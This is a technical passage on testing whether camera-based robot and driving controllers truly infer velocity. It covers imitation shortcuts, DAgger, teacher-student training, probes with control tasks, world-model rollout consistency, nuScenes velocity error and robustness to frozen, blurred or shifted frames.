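A single sharp image does not show speed, so the network's speed output is a learned estimate of how fast a car would normally be going in such a scene, not a measurement. According to Codevilla and colleagues, the network can use cues such as traffic lights, curves and free road ahead. The estimate is useful for deciding when to restart after a stop.

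### Good scores without using the images

A test on recorded data can hide this shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined planners that predict a car's path over the next three seconds. The usual test on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, compares this path with the one the human driver took. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing at the current speed is often nearly right.

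Their network Ego-MLP received only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command, without any images. The table compares it with two prominent camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that always continues straight at the current speed. "Own motion" means measurements such as the car's speed. The last two columns show how often the predicted path hit another object or crossed the edge of the road.

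| Planner | Average distance from driver's path | Hits object | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, images and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, images and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, images only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, images only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

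The network without images matched the camera-based planners on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. UniAD's images helped more clearly on the road-edge measure, which Li and colleagues introduced.

They also gave a trained VAD planner blank images. It could no longer detect objects, but its planning scores barely changed. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, it planned wildly impractical paths. Giving a planner the car's measured speed can still make the car safer, but developers should run both tests before concluding that the planner uses its cameras.

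### When small errors grow

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that causal confusion is the wrong diagnosis for these failures. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy could observe everything that determined the demonstrator's action. With unlimited data covering every situation, a sufficiently flexible network would therefore learn the right policy. When data are limited or the network is less flexible, some errors remain, and each one changes the inputs the policy receives next.

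Suppose the policy disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of recorded frames, and a run lasts $T$ steps. An early mistake can lead the machine into an unfamiliar situation, where every later action may be wrong. In the worst case, the total number of errors grows as $T^2\varepsilon$. If the policy instead has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, and a single mistake is easy to correct, the total grows as $T\varepsilon$. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the bound drops from 1,000 errors, or one at every step, to one error in the whole run.

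Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Easy:** The network can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Collecting enough demonstrations solves the problem.
- **Intermediate:** The network cannot do so, but the demonstrations include every situation the policy will meet, at least occasionally. If no situation is more than $C$ times as common in use as in the demonstrations, the error bound is $TC\varepsilon$. Developers can reduce this to about $T\varepsilon$ by using a simulator to find which situations the policy reaches, then adjusting the training accordingly.
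- **Hard:** The network cannot reproduce the demonstrator, and the policy reaches situations that the demonstrations never show. Someone has to demonstrate what to do there.

They found that ordinary imitation did very well on popular benchmarks, so they consider those benchmarks too easy to reveal the problem. They also accept that a policy can fail even with unlimited data if the demonstrator uses information that the policy never receives. This can happen with cameras, for example when a human driver feels the car slow down or sees a vehicle outside the camera's view.

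More of the same data is therefore enough only in the easy case. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, extra hours of ordinary driving made the inertia problem worse. Recordings in which the right action differs from the previous one would be more useful.

### Hiding the previous action

Wen and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from the network's internal features. An encoder turns the last two observations into features, and the policy uses them to choose an action. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from these features and the demonstrator's current action. Training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's predictions fail.

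The adversary receives the current action so that the encoder loses only the information about the previous action that the current one does not contain. Otherwise, the encoder might also discard information that the policy needs. On Hopper, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations grew tenfold, but its reward rose from 293 to 683. Choosing between the two policies by their error on recorded data would therefore have favored the worse one.

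A simpler method, randomly blanking the older observation during training, did worse than ordinary imitation on five of the six tasks. Blanking hides velocity as well as the previous action. The adversarial method's main limitation is that these policies received joint positions, not images. Wen and colleagues report that its improvement in image-based experiments was not yet significant.

### Long histories in recent robot policies

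Recent work on robots often tries to limit how much raw history the policy receives. *Workspace Models* (2026) argues that training on long histories takes more data than robot developers usually have, and proposes giving the policy a summary instead. *BPP* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to pick out important past frames. This can help a robot remember which steps it has completed. But these frames may be seconds apart, so the policy still needs some closely spaced frames to estimate velocity.

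In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question whether long raw histories are as harmful as earlier work suggests. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policies took up to 80 observations as input in simulation and 92 in a test on a real robot.

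With half the usual amount of data, longer histories reduced success on two of the three tasks that did not require a long memory. This drop shrank with more data. A transformer from earlier work often failed with long histories, while a convolutional network that used attention to select from past observations did much better. On the real robot, the convolutional network learned from only 100 demonstrations to scoop marshmallows exactly twice.

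In two of the simulated tasks, the robot had to move a block to the centre and then return it to its starting side. When policies with long histories moved the block both ways, they usually chose the correct side. Agarwal and colleagues therefore think these policies fail mainly because they don't learn the movement itself. They suspect overfitting to limited data, but note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

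One remedy for small datasets is to vary the length of the history during training. In one version, 80% of the training steps use the full history and the rest use a random shorter one. In another, training begins with short histories and gradually adds longer ones. The policy has to learn to act from recent frames, but can still use older ones when they help. With limited data, the method raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best policy trained on a fixed long history, depending on the task.

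In 2025, Torne and colleagues trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, to make its behaviour more consistent over time. This looks like the opposite of hiding past actions. Agarwal and colleagues' ordinary policies already predicted past actions and still sometimes failed with long histories. In their tests, part of the benefit of Torne and colleagues' method came from reusing an image encoder from a short-history policy without training it further.

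Predicting several future actions at once may also make a model less likely to copy its last action. In the braking example, repeating the last action is wrong for 0.2% of next-frame actions but 1.7% of all actions over the next 16 frames. Agarwal and colleagues report that *BPP* credits this kind of prediction with making long histories usable.

### Corrections and rewards from closed-loop operation

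The most direct remedy is to train on situations that the policy itself creates. DAgger, a widely used method, does this in four steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it and record what it observes.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right at each moment.
4. Add these answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

In the braking example, suppose the copier approaches ten obstacles without braking, and the driver labels 20 frames from each approach as "brake". Repeating the last action is wrong on all 200 new frames. Copying now matches 97.8% of the combined data, while the policy that uses the view of the road matches 99%.

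The table shows the rewards that Wen and colleagues report for four of their tasks. The DAgger policies received 1,000 answers from the demonstrator.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with adversary | DAgger | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
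| HalfCheetah | -38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The adversary did nearly as well as DAgger on three of these tasks without needing new answers from the demonstrator. But on Humanoid, even DAgger with 500,000 answers scored only 812, compared with the demonstrator's 4,963.

DAgger is easiest to use when the demonstrator is a program. Spencer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to give quick, precise commands when their commands do not affect the machine. Letting an unfinished policy drive a real car is also dangerous, so the corrections may have to come from a simulator.

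A policy that practises in a simulator may still learn to copy its previous action. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested several imitation methods with the previous action as an extra input. All the standard methods failed, including GAIL, which trains a policy until another network cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. A method that planned ahead before each action was much more robust.

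Reinforcement learning trains a policy on reward rather than on a demonstrator's actions. A policy that never brakes will crash and lose reward, even if its actions would have closely matched a recording. But the policy must learn to interpret images and control the machine at the same time, which can take many trials.

### Teachers that see the true velocities

Training with privileged information separates these two problems. A simulator provides every position and velocity exactly, so developers first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher that receives them. They then train a student to choose the same actions from camera frames alone. After training, the machine uses only the student. A student that learns only from recordings of the teacher can still learn to copy past actions, so developers often use DAgger, with the teacher supplying the correct actions.

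*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with reinforcement learning directly from frames, in simulation, on a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid, with three frames as input. When the motors carried out commands exactly, students trained with DAgger earned the most reward on all three tasks. They also learned faster, even counting the time to train the teacher. Students trained only on recordings were competitive on the walker but not on the two harder tasks.

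The students did well even though velocities were hard to read from the frames. In a separate test, networks predicted the full state of the simulated body. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, the error for one ankle's angular velocity was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for an elbow's angle.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motor commands of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning caught up with the students and then outperformed them. A longer frame stack sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help the students.

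Their theory offers an explanation. Suppose each observation identifies the state correctly except with a small probability $\delta$, when it may be misleading. If the machine responds predictably, earlier frames can correct a misleading one. For a run of $H$ steps, a machine with $S$ possible states and a student that remembers $L$ frames and actions, the loss compared with the teacher is at most about

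$$c\,\delta+2H\sqrt S\,(8\delta)^{L/2},$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $\delta=1\%$, each extra frame multiplies the second term by 0.28. If random disturbances keep changing the state, however, old frames say less about the present. Song and colleagues prove that in some such cases the student's behaviour must differ from the teacher's by an amount that grows with $\delta H$ up to a limit, however many frames it remembers.

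Reinforcement learning can do better than imitation because the robot does not have to copy a teacher that has more information. For example, a robot might have to cross the path of a moving trolley. A teacher that knows the trolley's speed crosses ahead of a slow trolley and waits for a fast one. A student that cannot tell the two apart may learn the average of these actions and cross at half speed, which could cause a collision. With reinforcement learning, the robot can learn that waiting is safer whenever it is unsure of the speed.

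A different teacher can reduce this problem. When the student's motors were noisy, Song and colleagues got better results from teachers trained with even more noise, substantially better for the humanoid and modestly better for the dog. These teachers' actions were easier to predict from the frames, probably because each acted more consistently in similar states. When the motors were exact, the best teacher was one trained without the extra noise.

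The experiments used artificial noise and included no tasks in which the robot must search for information. A teacher that is always given an object's position does not need to turn the camera towards it, so a student cannot learn to do this from the teacher. For such tasks, Song and colleagues point to asymmetric actor-critic methods, which train the policy by reinforcement learning on frames while a second network that receives the true state evaluates its actions.

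## Checking whether the network has inferred velocity

A controller trained by any of these methods can earn a high score without inferring velocity. The task may hardly need it, as with the simulated robot arm that kept most of its score after losing its velocity inputs. The test runs may be so alike that the controller can guess the speed from position alone. Or the controller may just repeat its last action. To rule these out, an engineer has to examine the network's internal values and change the frames it receives.

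### Training a probe

A probe is a small model trained to read a physical quantity out of a frozen network's internal representation. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the controller in a simulator, or on a machine tracked by motion capture, and record the network's internal values $z_t$ together with the true velocity $v_t$.
2. Keep the network fixed and train the probe to predict $v_t$ from $z_t$.
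3. Measure the probe's error on whole runs that were left out of its training.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one and tested on the next can do well by memorising. The probe should take its values from the layer that the policy reads.

The simplest probe is linear, $\hat v = w\cdot z + b$. If it succeeds, the velocity can be calculated from $z$, but the network may not have done the calculation. For example, if $z$ merely contains the positions $p_0$ and $p_1$ from two stacked frames, a probe with weights $-1/\Delta$ and $1/\Delta$ calculates the velocity itself. A useful control is therefore to train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. If the error is just as low, training the network has not made the velocity any easier to read.

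A high error may mean that the velocity is missing, or that the probe is too simple or has too little data to decode it.

### Controls for the probe

A large probe can learn patterns that have nothing to do with velocity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels for comparison. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In their tests on language models, linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as larger ones, with higher selectivity.

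Velocity is a number rather than a category, so the comparison uses errors instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values, trains the probe on them, and calculates

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}.$$

A result of 1 means the probe is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than the control. Because its velocities are shuffled, the control can do little better than guess the average. If a cart's speed is typically 0.5 m/s away from its average, the control's error is about 0.5 m/s, and a probe with 10% of that error is off by 0.05 m/s. Percentages make it easy to compare quantities, but an acceptable error should be set in physical units, based on what the control loop can tolerate.

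Shuffling labels frame by frame can make the control too easy to beat. If every run starts at rest and speeds up, a probe can predict speed from the time since the start, even if the network has not inferred velocity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps labels between whole trajectories, which keeps such patterns in the control.

Another control is to train a probe without using the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, does this with a classifier trained only on the letter patterns of the text. For a camera-based controller, the equivalent is a probe that receives only the current position and angle. If it predicts velocity nearly as well as a probe that reads the network's activations, the test runs are too alike, and the engineer should add random pushes to vary them.

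### Errors at different speeds

A low average error can hide large errors during fast motion. Suppose the speeds in the training data average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and two frames give the speed with noise of 0.32 m/s, as in the earlier camera example. If both are Gaussian, the estimate with the smallest squared error multiplies the measured speed by

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.32^2}\approx0.71.$$

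The speed estimate is 29% too low on average, an error of 0.03 m/s for an object moving at 0.1 m/s but 0.44 m/s for one moving at 1.5 m/s. Fast motion is rare in the data, so these larger errors have little effect on the average error.

If velocity estimates are pulled toward the average, a plot of estimated against true velocity has a slope below one. The probe may cause some of this flattening, because it is also trained to minimise squared error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that velocity errors on a cart-pole grew at high speeds, both for networks trained on images and for networks given the true state.

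### Changing the history

Even an accurate probe does not show that the policy uses the velocity. One way to check is to alter $z$ in the direction that a linear probe reads as velocity and see whether the action changes as it should. Deleting that direction is less informative. *Refit the Probe* states in its full title that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". If the action stays the same, the network may also encode the velocity elsewhere.

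An engineer can test the network by changing its input frames, which requires no access to its internal values. The simplest change is to cut the history to one frame. If the engineer retrains the network this way, a new probe's velocity error should rise to the level of the control. If it doesn't, either the images contain another clue to velocity, such as motion blur, or position predicts velocity in the data. Cutting the history without retraining shows whether the network depends on it, but performance could also drop because the input is unfamiliar.

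A more precise test is to show the network the same last frame after different histories. In a simulator, the engineer can choose two states with equal positions and opposite velocities and generate the frames that lead up to each. On a real machine, the engineer can record the frames that follow a chosen moment and reverse them so that they end at that moment. Suppose a pole passes through upright while rotating right at 20 degrees per second, filmed every 20 milliseconds. The normal history shows angles of $-0.8$, $-0.4$ and $0$ degrees, and the reversed later frames show $0.8$, $0.4$ and $0$. Both sequences end with the same image, but their velocities have opposite signs.

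With $d=6$, the correction from the controller in the earlier pole example should differ by $6\times40=240$ degrees per second squared between the two cases. If a policy gives the same action for both, and the motor was not already at its limit, the policy is not using the velocity.

If the policy's actions differ between the two histories, it uses the history, though perhaps only to infer and repeat its last action. Playing frames backwards reverses the velocity but not the acceleration. If the engineer picks a moment when the push was steady, the original and reversed histories therefore imply the same last push, and a policy that only copies that push will choose the same action for both. This test does not work for robot arms whose actions are target positions, because the policy can infer the last action from the velocity. Reversed recordings also misrepresent friction, which appears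 to speed objects up.

The freezing test replaces all the earlier frames with copies of the latest one, which should bring the velocity estimate to zero. A recurrent network needs enough copies for its memory of the real motion to fade. If the estimate stays well above zero, it probably comes from the scene's appearance, as in Codevilla and colleagues' driving network. But a leaning pole cannot stay still without a push, so a strange output may also mean that the network's training included no such sequence.

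These tests can show that velocity affects the action in the right direction. Closed-loop tests with unexpected pushes are still needed to show whether the estimate is good enough to keep control.

### Testing the predictions of a world model

World models need a further test, because they also predict how the internal state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call theirs latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded run, then predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, without new images. The result $\hat z_H$ is compared with $z_H$, the state that the same model infers when it does see the images. Over all runs $e$ and all components $j$ of the state,

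$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_{e,j}\left(z^{(j)}_{e,H}-\hat z^{(j)}_{e,H}\right)^2}{\sum_{e,j}\left(z^{(j)}_{e,H}-\bar z^{(j)}_{H}\right)^2},$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average over runs. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% is no better than always predicting the average, and the score can be negative.

LRC needs a probe alongside it, since a network that encodes every image as nearly the same numbers produces encodings that are easy to predict but useless. A probe is not enough on its own either, because it can decode the state even when the model's predictions are poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a cart-pole planner the exact state and an exact simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. The state could still be decoded perfectly, but LRC and reward both fell. When they kept the simulator exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC could fall sharply while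 reward stayed high, so a low LRC does not always mean poor control.

### Three world models on simple tasks

They applied both tests to three world models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, while TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing images. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), does neither. It learns to predict its own next internal state, and a second training term keeps its encodings from collapsing.

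The tasks were Pendulum and CartPole, in which the controller has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and Reacher, in which a two-link arm has to touch a target. For each task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four copies of each model on images and four on the true state, using different random seeds. They tested the models on 1,000 runs of 100 steps, with random actions to cover a wide range of positions and speeds. The probes were networks with two hidden layers. Errors are percentages of the shuffled-target control's error.

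The probes recovered positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3–22%. Models given the true state did consistently better on velocity than those trained on images, but the difference for positions was small.

To find out how much the missing velocities mattered, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained more versions on CartPole. Some received one image instead of three, and some received the true velocities along with the images. In the prediction test, the researchers supplied the velocities only at the start. Each cell in the table gives LRC after 10 steps, then the velocity error. DreamerV3 has no one-image version because it already takes one image at a time and keeps its history in recurrent memory.

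| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% / 2.3% | 97.4% / 1.2% | 100.0% / 0.7% |
| Images with history | 63.8% / 9.5% | 29.6% / 11.5% | 96.7% / 10.2% |
| Images with history and true velocity | 37.9% / 8.1% | 80.8% / 1.9% | 99.6% / 1.3% |
| One image | – | 27.7% / 130.6% | 79.4% / 130.4% |
| One image and true velocity | – | 79.5% / 1.8% | 99.3% / 1.3% |

With one image, the velocity error rose to about 130%, so the images contained no usable information about speed. An error above 100% is worse than the control's, and the probe probably overfit. Supplying the true velocities cut the error to 1–2% in TD-MPC2 and LeWM. DreamerV3's error barely changed and its predictions got worse, possibly because its memory received the velocities when it processed an image but not when it predicted ahead.

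With one image, the probe could not recover velocity from LeWM at all, yet LeWM still reached an LRC of 79.4%. A fairly high LRC over a short time therefore does not prove that a model has inferred velocity. In TD-MPC2, the probe recovered velocity far better with three images than with one, but LRC was almost the same. The two LRC scores are not strictly comparable, because each version predicts its own internal state, but they suggest that the model did not use velocity well in its predictions.

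The probe that produced the 10.2% for LeWM trained on images received three consecutive internal states, so it could have calculated the velocity itself from changes in position.

Reward was a poor guide to these differences. TD-MPC2 earned 865 with one image and the true velocities, almost as much as the 878 it earned with the true state, but its LRC after 30 steps was 5.0%, compared with 83.4%. A controller that gets a new image at every step has less need for accurate long predictions, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may also compensate for inaccurate ones. Losing the velocity did not lower LeWM's reward, which was 151 with three images and 171 with one. Both are far below the 757 it earned with the true state.

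When LeWM was given three images, supplying the velocities as well raised its reward only to 178, so something else was also limiting it. One possible cause is the complicated relation between pixels and physical state. To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true CartPole state through up to three layers that scrambled the numbers without losing information. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three.

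The random actions in the test may have put DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage. Both had trained on their own behaviour, whereas half of LeWM's training runs used the same kind of random actions. Comparisons between different models are therefore less reliable than comparisons between versions of the same model. The random actions cannot explain TD-MPC2's drop from 97.4% with the true state to 29.6% with images, because both versions were tested in the same way.

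The tasks are deliberately simple, with no randomness and few moving parts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every world model has these faults. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test, which measures how closely each predicted step follows a formula for motion alone. The paper argues that world models tend to continue a motion without properly accounting for the forces behind it. A model with this fault could infer the current velocity correctly and still mispredict the effect of braking.

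### Velocity error in driving

Driving researchers usually test velocity as an output of the system, so no probe is needed. The nuScenes benchmark, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) introduced in *nuScenes*, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Detectors have to find other road users and estimate their velocities. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within 2 m of a labelled object of the same class, measured on the ground. Its velocity error is

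$$\lVert\hat v-v\rVert=\sqrt{(\hat v_x-v_x)^2+(\hat v_y-v_y)^2}.$$

If a car drives straight ahead at 5 m/s and the detector reports 4 m/s ahead and 1 m/s to the left, the error is 1.4 m/s. The benchmark averages the errors within each class, then across classes, leaving out traffic cones and barriers because they do not move.

This average ignores objects that the detector misses. If the detector finds less than 10% of the objects in a class, the benchmark sets the error for that class to 1 m/s, which may be lower than the real error. Confident detections also count for more, because the benchmark takes a running average within each class, starting with the most confident detection.

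Like a probe result, a velocity error needs a baseline. One camera system in Caesar and colleagues' tests reported zero velocity for every object and had an error of 1.73 m/s. MonoDIS, the best camera system in the 2019 challenge, used single images and did little better, with an error of 1.55 m/s. The comparison is rough because each system's average covers only the objects it found.

Huang and Huang (2022), in *BEVDet4D*, measured how adding a second frame affects velocity error. They started with BEVDet, which combines images from six cameras into a map of features seen from above. BEVDet4D also keeps the map from an earlier moment. On the validation data, the small version's velocity error fell from 0.909 to 0.337 m/s. On the test data, the error was 0.979 m/s for BEVDet and 0.301 m/s for the large version of BEVDet4D.

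The second frame did not help by itself. Huang and Huang added their changes one at a time:

| Version | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Single frame | 0.909 |
| Earlier map added | 1.544 |
| Earlier map shifted for the car's forward and sideways motion | 1.186 |
| Network predicts displacement instead of velocity | 0.479 |
| Extra processing of each map before they are joined | 0.479 |
| More weight on velocity in training | 0.435 |
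| Earlier map also rotated for the car's turning | 0.376 |
| Time between frames varied in training | 0.328 |

Without the shift, a parked vehicle seems to move whenever the car carrying the camera does. If that car approaches at 10 m/s, the parked vehicle is 5 m closer after half a second. Predicting displacement helped most, probably because the time between frames varied, so the same displacement could correspond to different velocities.

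BEVDet4D worked best with frames about 1.25 seconds apart, but Caesar and colleagues' definition of the detection task allows only 0.5 seconds of past data. If the velocity is the displacement divided by the 1.25-second gap, the estimate for a car braking at 4 m/s² is 2.5 m/s too high. This would barely raise the average error if few of the test vehicles were braking hard.

BEVDet4D uses only cameras to detect other road users, but it also needs the car's own motion. In nuScenes, this comes from odometry and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Any error in the car's own speed would pass directly into the velocities BEVDet4D estimates for everything around the car.

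In the freezing test, the tester repeats one image. If the recorded motion still has the car moving at 10 m/s, a correct detector should output a speed of 10 m/s for parked vehicles, because they appear to keep pace with the car. For the output to be zero, the tester has to set the car's recorded motion to zero as well.

BEVDet4D dates from 2022, so cameras may now do better than its 0.301 m/s. *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines several types of sensor, reports 0.221 m/s on the same test set. Moving cars in nuScenes average 6.6 m/s and moving pedestrians 1.3 m/s, so an error of 0.3 m/s is about 5% of the average car's speed but 23% of the average pedestrian's. Evaluations should therefore report errors by class and speed.

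A good nuScenes score may also not carry over to other traffic. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on scenes with emergency vehicles, such as a fast ambulance interrupting stop-and-go traffic. The detectors located vehicles to within about 0.56 m on average, but their velocity errors exceeded 3.1 m/s. After checking for mistakes in signs and axes, *SIREN-Bench* attributes the errors to speeds that differ from those in the nuScenes training data.

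## Testing the controller on changed and corrupted images

A controller that infers velocity well from clean images may do so poorly when the lens fogs over, the camera skips a frame or a shadow crosses the floor. Tests of object recognition can miss this problem because the velocity estimate depends on small differences between frames, which a fault can corrupt while every object remains easy to recognise.

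### Sorting faults by their effect on velocity

Suppose an object moves at 3 m/s and a camera films it at 20 frames a second, so the object travels 15 cm between frames. If the camera repeats a frame instead of delivering a new one, the object appears to stand still. In the next frame it is 30 cm further on, so it appears to move at 6 m/s.

Fitting a line to four frames reduces the largest error from 3 to 0.9 m/s but spreads the error over four estimates instead of two. Starting at the repeated frame, the estimates are 2.1, 2.7, 3.3 and 3.9 m/s, and then they return to 3 m/s. If the camera skips a frame instead, correct time stamps solve the problem because the software can divide 30 cm by 0.1 seconds. They do not help when a repeated frame carries a new time stamp.

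A constant position error cancels out of the velocity estimate, but a 2 cm error that appears suddenly adds a false speed of 0.4 m/s to one estimate. If the tracker is typically off by 2 cm in a new random direction at each measurement, the typical speed error is 0.57 m/s for as long as the fault lasts.

Robot benchmarks include both kinds of error. *PEAfowl* (2026) gives each camera one calibration error for the whole run, while *RoboPRO* (2026) randomly shifts the image by up to 5 pixels in every frame. For a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels and an object 10 m away, a 5-pixel shift moves the object's apparent position by 12.5 cm. If every whole-pixel shift from −5 to 5 is equally likely in each new frame, the typical error of a two-frame speed estimate is 2.2 m/s.

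A constant fault cancels out of the velocity estimate only if it shifts the whole image by the same amount. If the camera is knocked closer, so that the object looks 10% larger, the estimated speed is 10% too high. If the camera rolls by 10 degrees, an object moving horizontally at 3 m/s also seems to rise or fall at about 0.5 m/s.

If every time stamp is 50 milliseconds late, the intervals between frames are still right, and so is the speed calculated from them. But a system that combines the camera with a second sensor will match each image with a reading taken 50 milliseconds later, when the object has moved 15 cm.

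Blur spreads a moving object along its path, and the middle of the smear shows where the object was halfway through the exposure. Suppose each frame is time-stamped at the start of its exposure, and the camera lengthens the exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds between two frames as the scene darkens. The time stamps are 50 milliseconds apart, but the midpoints of the exposures are 67.5 milliseconds apart, so an object moving at 3 m/s appears to move at about 4 m/s. Later estimates are correct on average but noisier, because a 12 cm smear is harder to locate than a sharp object.

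In low light, a camera can lengthen the exposure, which adds blur, or amplify the signal, which adds noise. Some cameras also lower their frame rate. If the rate drops to 10 frames a second and the software still divides by 0.05 seconds, every estimated speed doubles. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports 80 runs of four learned policies on a real robot arm, in normal light and in about one-eleventh of it. The cameras compensated for most of the change and the recorded images were barely darker, so the result is better evidence about the cameras than about the policies. A low-light test should record exposure, amplification and frame rate as well as the light in the room.

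An image that has lost texture has fewer points to track. If a system averages 100 points with independent errors, the average has a tenth of the error of a single point. If only four points are left, the average has half the error of a single point, so the velocity error is five times as large as with 100 points.

Averaging more frames does not remove the error caused by a moving background. Suppose an object moves at 3 m/s, but 30% of the tracked points lie on a curtain moving at 1 m/s in the opposite direction. The average velocity of the points is then 1.8 m/s. The median is still about 3 m/s, but it too fails once most of the points lie on the curtain. Shadows can cause similar errors. A drone's shadow travels with it and stays in roughly the same place in a downward-facing camera's image, so points along the shadow's edge make the drone appear to be hovering.

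### From a wrong estimate to unfamiliar images

Suppose a vehicle estimates its speed from camera images to hold 3 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s² for every 1 m/s that the estimate falls below this target. If the image freezes while the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s, the estimate drops to zero and the vehicle accelerates at 6 m/s². After half a second, it is moving at 6 m/s.

When live images return, the scene moves twice as far between frames and the blur is twice as long. If the training data contained no speeds above 4 m/s, the network may underestimate the new speed and brake too little. It then keeps receiving images unlike any in its training data, even though the camera is working again. Dean and colleagues' condition on perception error is meant to stop this cycle.

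Tests on recorded images cannot detect this problem, because the next image is the same whatever the controller does. Recorded images are still useful for measuring how a fault changes the first estimate, but testing whether the machine recovers requires running the controller in closed loop.

### Blanked and frozen frames

Hausknecht and Stone tested missing frames in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* by blanking each Atari screen with a probability of one half. In Pong, they compared two networks trained on this flickering game. One received the last ten screens at once, while the other, a recurrent network, received one screen at a time and trained on sequences of ten.

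Ten screens are a sensible choice for this test because a stack of four would contain fewer than two visible screens 31% of the time, too few to show the ball's speed. With ten, this happens only 1% of the time.

In flickering Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the recurrent network scored 12.1 and the stacked network −9.9. Across ten flickering games, however, recurrence gave no systematic advantage. The only other statistically significant difference was on Beam Rider, where the stacked network scored 1,686 and the recurrent one 618. Training on blanked frames did not restore normal performance on that game. Without flicker, the same designs had scored 6,923 and 3,269, respectively.

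Good results with blanked frames are weak evidence that a controller can handle frozen ones. A network can learn to ignore a blank frame because it is easy to recognise as a fault, but a repeated frame looks like a valid picture of an object that has stopped.

*WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robot arms, tests how policies handle frozen images. In two tasks, turning a valve and opening a hatch, the robot's wrist camera kept sending its first image for the entire run. None of the policies completed either task, although they still received current measurements of the robot's own position. The policies clearly needed fresh images, but the test does not show whether they could complete the tasks if the image froze for only half a second.

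### Moving cameras and backgrounds

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the appearance of six simulated control tasks without changing their physics. It varies the colours of objects, replaces the background with video and moves the camera. Each change can stay fixed during a run or vary smoothly from frame to frame.

Policies were first trained on clean images and then tested on changed ones. The best policies lost half their score when the camera was moved to random viewpoints up to 18 degrees away and at varying distances. They also lost half when an unfamiliar background was blended in at less than 10%, but they tolerated large changes in colour. Whether the changes were fixed or moving made no clear difference. The unfamiliar appearance may have been enough to make the policies fail, with or without false motion.

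Stone and colleagues then trained policies with all three changes together. The table gives scores for Soft Actor-Critic with RAD, which randomly shifts its training images. The "easy" setting allows viewpoints up to 9 degrees away and uses four background videos, while "medium" allows up to 18 degrees and uses eight.

| Setting | Six-task average: fixed / moving | Cart-pole swing-up: fixed / moving |
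|---|---|---|
| No changes | 836 | 843 |
| Easy | 182 / 270 | 360 / 297 |
| Medium | 113 / 89 | 272 / 192 |

On the cart-pole, moving changes hurt performance more than fixed ones at both levels, but averaged over six tasks, fixed changes hurt more in the easy setting. Stone and colleagues suggest that moving changes can help training by adding variety. The experiment did not measure velocity, so it cannot separate the effects of false motion from those of other difficulties.

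Engineers should test combinations of faults, because together they can do more damage than separate tests suggest. In the medium setting with moving changes, the score fell to 45% of the clean score with camera movement alone, 71% with colour changes alone and 81% with background changes alone. If these effects multiplied, 26% would remain with all three. Only 11% did, barely more than for a policy whose camera faced away from the task.

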